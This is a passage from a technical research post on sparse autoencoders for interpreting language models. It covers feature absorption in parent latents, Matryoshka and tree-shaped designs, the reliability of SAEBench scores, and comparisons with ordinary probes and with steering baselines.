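Evidence that the language model itself uses the parent's direction when the child is present would help settle the question. The ablation on "short" comes close, because the model's spelling depended on the part of one latent that lay along the direction for S. But the probe learned that direction from S words in general. A stricter experiment would estimate the parent's direction without any examples of the child.

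For "animal" and "bird", a researcher could estimate a unit direction $v$ by contrasting mammals, fish and reptiles with things that are not animals. They could then run the model on sentences about birds, replace the activation $x$ with $x - (x \cdot v)\,v$, and measure how well the model still answers questions about whether a robin is an animal. The same edit on sentences about fish would show how large an effect to expect. Removing random directions of the same size would show how much damage any edit does, and questions about flight would show whether the edit affects only the parent concept, "animal".

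| Experiment | If birds share the parent's direction | If "animal" only summarises separate concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Remove $v$ from sentences about birds | Answers about being an animal get worse, as they do for fish | Little change |
| Read out $v$ on birds, which played no part in estimating it | About as strong as for other animals | Weak or absent |
| Replace the offset for birds with the one for fish | The kind of animal changes, but not whether it is an animal | Both may change |

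In the first row, a positive result would show that an "animal" latent that does not activate on birds misses something the model uses. In the second column, an absorbed code would lose nothing the model uses, and the only remaining objection would be that its labels are misleading. Results could also differ between layers or concepts. For example, first letters might share one direction while legal topics do not.

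Even a positive result for "animal" would not show that the model has a single tree, because the same experiment could succeed for "scientist", "German" and "starts with E" on sentences about Einstein. Each of those concepts would then merit a latent that fires on his name, and a dictionary that included only one of these parent latents would omit the other two.

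## Do hierarchy-aware objectives give more useful latents?

Nested losses, tree-shaped architectures and penalties on similar directions all reduce absorption, at least for first-letter features. If incomplete parent latents are a practical problem, repairing them should help with tasks such as detecting a concept, removing it or steering the model's output. Enough common tests exist to check this for Matryoshka autoencoders, but not for most of the other designs.

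### The SAEBench tasks

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on the same data in the same order. The autoencoders had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and were trained on activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M. SAEBench has seven measures besides absorption.

- **Loss recovered** compares the language model's next-token predictions before and after the reconstruction replaces the original activation.
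- **Automated interpretability** has one language model describe a latent and then predict from that description which new texts will activate it.
- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier on the few latents whose activations differ most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a programming language.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned an unwanted cue. For example, a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses learns gender along with profession. SCR turns off the latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set.
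- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** turns off the latents most important for one class and checks that only that class's classifier gets worse.
- **RAVEL** tries to change one fact about an entity without changing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language.
- **Unlearning** suppresses latents to remove knowledge of dangerous biology, while checking that answers on other subjects stay correct.

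The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on the balanced set, and the ideal classifier learned the profession directly. Of all these tasks, SCR has the clearest link to absorption. If narrower latents have absorbed part of the gender direction, turning off the general gender latent leaves that part in place.

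### Matryoshka's lead and the reliability of the scores

Matryoshka autoencoders came first on five of the eight measures, mainly at an L0 between 40 and 200. However, two of the researchers behind SAEBench also worked on the Matryoshka paper, and a later audit casts doubt on some of the measures. That audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), is by the lead researcher on the original absorption paper. It tested six of the suite's evaluations, including a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, by repeating each one with different random seeds, tracking the scores during training and, where possible, comparing them with known features in artificial data.

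| Measure | Matryoshka in SAEBench | Finding of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Best | Not tested |
| Sparse probing | Best at usual L0, but scores differ little between designs | Tracks the true features reasonably well |
| RAVEL | Best | Combined score is very repeatable, but artificial data cannot test it |
| SCR | Best on Gemma-2-2B, no advantage on Pythia-160M | Fails several checks |
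| TPP | Best | Fails several checks |
| Automated interpretability | Not best | Fairly repeatable, but artificial data cannot test it |
| Unlearning | Not best | Not tested |
| Loss recovered | Worse than TopK and BatchTopK | Not tested as a measure of latent quality |

Besides being noisy, SCR and TPP can fail to track the quality of an autoencoder. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the true features of an artificial data set and compared it with 35 trained autoencoders. With ten latents turned off, 11 of the trained autoencoders scored higher on SCR than the perfect one. At the same setting, TPP had a correlation of $-0.03$ with how closely an autoencoder's decoder directions matched the true ones. With 500 latents turned off, both scores fell as training on Gemma-2-2B progressed.

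SAEBench turns off 20 latents in its main results. With ten turned off, SCR still had a correlation of $+0.65$ with how well the latents matched the true directions, so Matryoshka's lead on SCR may partly reflect better latents. But SCR cannot establish this, because it ranks a perfect dictionary below trained ones. The failures also make it less surprising that SCR and TPP had favoured different weights for the inner levels of the balanced Matryoshka autoencoder.

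RAVEL and sparse probing are therefore the better evidence that Matryoshka latents are more useful, but neither isolates the effect of absorption. RAVEL's learned selection of latents to edit can include an absorbing latent along with its parent. In sparse probing, ReLU autoencoders with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 scored best when the classifier could use only one latent.

The benchmarks are even less informative about small changes to a design. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with different numbers of levels, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants more clearly than chance would. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL's combined score and the newer sparse probing scores with one and five latents. On several other scores, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. Researchers therefore have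 little basis for choosing the number of levels by usefulness, even though that number affects absorption.

### Why probing may not register a repaired parent

A short calculation shows how much difference to expect in sparse probing. Suppose a parent's latent never fires by mistake but misses a fraction $m$ of the inputs that contain its concept. On a test set in which half the inputs contain the concept, its accuracy is

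$$1 - \frac{m}{2} .$$

Chanin estimates that in the original version of sparse probing with one latent, two single runs have to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. To produce a difference that large, a repair would have to recover about 7% of the concept's occurrences, averaged over all the tasks. In the newer version, a difference of 0.004 is enough, which corresponds to about 0.8% of occurrences.

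Nesting lowered the absorption rate for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05, a reduction far larger than either threshold. If every absorbed token were a miss, single-latent accuracy would rise by 0.22. Yet Karvonen and colleagues found only small differences between designs on sparse probing. Absorption may be less common for professions and topics than for first letters. Averaging each latent's activations over all the tokens in a text, as the test does, may also hide absorption. For example, a latent for legal writing that fails to fire on the word "plaintiff" can still have a high average over a page of a contract.

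Giving the classifier more latents hides absorption further, because it can combine the parent's latent with the absorbing ones. Probing with several latents therefore tests whether the dictionary contains the information, while absorption is about whether one latent is enough.

### Known features and known trees

Artificial data avoid some of these difficulties because researchers know which features are present. The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso contains 128 trees, each with four levels. Each parent has four children, and no two children of the same parent occur together. Across all the trees, the levels contain 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's, and some features in different trees are correlated.

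Two scores measure success. The first is the average cosine similarity between decoder directions and the true features they are paired with. The second is the F1 score of each latent as a detector of the feature it matches best. The table compares five designs on a version with deeper trees, all at an L0 of 25. Results on the standard version followed the same general pattern.

| Design | Recovery of true features | Reconstruction | Results on language models |
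|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Best | Poor | Leads five SAEBench measures, reconstructs slightly worse |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate | Intermediate | Both among the stronger designs |
| Matching pursuit | Poor | Best | Reconstructs well, scores poorly on SAEBench |
| Standard l1 | Poor | Poor | Worst on loss recovered, behind on most other measures |

The rankings agree well with those on language models, although the entry for matching pursuit is based on a separate experiment by Chanin. On both kinds of data, better reconstruction does not reliably mean better latents. This is clearest for matching pursuit. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between feature directions by putting the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit reconstructed the data better but recovered the features less well.

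However, the artificial data suit Matryoshka autoencoders particularly well. The Matryoshka prefixes had 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three sizes match those of the top three levels of the standard trees. Higher-level features are also more common than lower-level ones, even across different trees, so a loss that places the most useful latents first should tend to place parents before children. In language, by contrast, a general concept from a rare subject can be much less common than a specific concept from everyday life. The version with deeper trees matches the prefixes less closely, but its more general features still seem to be more common.

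The Matryoshka autoencoders also had a specially adapted loss for reviving unused latents, which improved their results, especially at low L0. How the designs rank can also change with the data. When feature strengths varied very widely, the standard l1 autoencoders matched the true directions best, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why.

Still, even the best design detected the features less accurately than linear probes did. Hedging might explain this gap, but the possible lack of a single hierarchy in language models cannot, because these data contain known trees.

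### Comparisons with ordinary probes

A dictionary can outperform other dictionaries and still do worse than a simpler method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on autoencoder latents with five standard kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations, using 113 yes-or-no tasks that ranged from identifying front-page headlines to detecting ungrammatical sentences. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which have no nested loss.

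For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score, first from the standard classifiers alone and then with the autoencoder classifiers added. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder classifier was chosen for 14 tasks, but adding these classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced. With mislabelled training data, ordinary logistic regression did better than the autoencoder classifiers in a direct comparison.

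Earlier work reported a small advantage for autoencoders when a classifier could use a whole text instead of its last token. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced part of this result. On 60 tasks, taking each latent's highest activation in the text raised the autoencoders' share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6%. When the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to use, that share fell to 8.7%.

The same study tested whether newer autoencoders do better, using eight SAEBench designs on Gemma-2-2B that ranged from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka. With 16 latents per classifier, newer designs performed slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence against a large practical benefit from nesting. It is not decisive, because a classifier with 16 latents can make up for some absorption, and a trend over eight designs is a weak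 test of Matryoshka in particular.

Autoencoders did help to find problems in the data. One latent fired on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the official labels were ungrammatical. Logistic regression also exposed the mislabelling, but the single latent was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. That latent came from an autoencoder with a million latents and no mechanism for protecting parents. The companion post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* calls it reasonable to pursue more ambitious versions of the method, but separates this from the belief that current autoencoders work well.

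Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result when they tested whether autoencoders help detect harmful intent in user prompts that differ from the training prompts. The autoencoders underperformed, and the team announced in the title of its 2025 report that it would give autoencoder research a lower priority. It still released Gemma Scope 2, which uses a nested loss, later that year.

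### Steering and concept detection

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma Scope autoencoders on detecting concepts and on steering the model's answers towards them. For each of two layers in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from existing descriptions of the autoencoders' latents. One language model wrote example texts for each concept, and another rated the steered answers for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept.

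Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by finetuning. The difference in means (the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it) was among the best methods for detection. The autoencoders were not competitive on either task. The supervised methods had an advantage because the autoencoders learned their latents without labels, but that advantage required only 144 labelled examples per concept.

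A later paper, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), disputes the result on steering. It applies the AxBench ratings to Gemma-2-9B with text from Stack Exchange forums, and according to its full title, autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". Even if this holds, it does not show whether repairing parent latents helps. That would require comparing autoencoders that differ only in absorption.

Good scores may also not depend on training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), cited by Chanin, found that baselines with random features matched trained autoencoders on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing, so a good score on these measures is weak evidence of a correct hierarchy. Karvonen and colleagues got more encouraging results from a different control. Autoencoders trained on Pythia-1B did much better on sparse probing and SCR, but worse on TPP, than autoencoders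 trained on a version of the model with random weights.

### Which failures absorption could explain

Absorption should matter most when someone uses a single latent to detect or remove a general concept. It could contribute to the poor results of Gemma Scope autoencoders in those cases.

The failures of larger classifiers are harder to attribute to absorption. Kantamneni and colleagues trained some classifiers on 128 latents, enough to include many absorbing ones, but these classifiers still did worse than ordinary probes on average. Other plausible causes are that the autoencoder's reconstruction error contains useful information or that the dictionary has no latents for the concept. Autoencoders with a higher L0 gave better classifiers, which is consistent with either lower absorption or better reconstruction.

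Steering adds a latent's decoder direction whether or not the latent would have fired. Absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction correct in the toy model, so it should do little harm to steering. Hedging tilts that direction and could do more harm. A better absorption score is therefore not a strong reason to expect better steering.

Wrong descriptions also cause errors. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places almost perfectly, although its automatic description was about researchers and scientific authors. A test that takes its concepts from such descriptions would count this latent as a failure even if it had no absorption.

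One case from their study could involve absorption, though they did not test for it. A latent for "living room" separated English texts containing the phrase from those without it almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. When they translated the test texts into French, this dropped to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase. The latent may have always represented only the English phrase, or a French latent may have absorbed part of a more general concept. Measuring which latents supply the "living room" direction in French would help distinguish these explanations.

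### The missing comparisons

None of these broad comparisons includes H-SAE, the feature forest or Tree SAE, so the evidence on usefulness comes almost entirely from nested prefixes. Papers on the tree-structured designs report absorption and reconstruction, but they use different models, layers and limits on active latents, so we can't tell from these results whether parent-child links add anything to a Matryoshka loss.

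A fair comparison would have to count sublatents as part of the width and every active sublatent towards L0. It would also have to equalize training time. SAEBench trains every design on the same amount of text, but a Matryoshka autoencoder takes about 50% longer to train on it. With that extra time, a standard autoencoder could be trained on more text or have a wider dictionary.

The artificial benchmark would be a practical place to start. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report training times of 15 to 20 minutes per autoencoder on one H100 GPU, so ten designs with five runs each would take less than a day if the tree-structured ones trained at a similar speed. The trees should include rare parents and children that can occur together, since the present version doesn't model either realistically. The benchmark should also report how often each parent's latent misses each child, so that absorption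 and hedging are not averaged together.

Researchers could adapt the bird experiment proposed earlier for the "animal" direction to compare autoencoders for language models. They would select the best single latent for "animal" without using texts about birds, then count how many bird texts it misses. If ordinary probes trained on the same examples generalise to birds, and absorption is what makes single latents unreliable, a Matryoshka latent should miss fewer bird texts than a BatchTopK latent with the same false-alarm rate.
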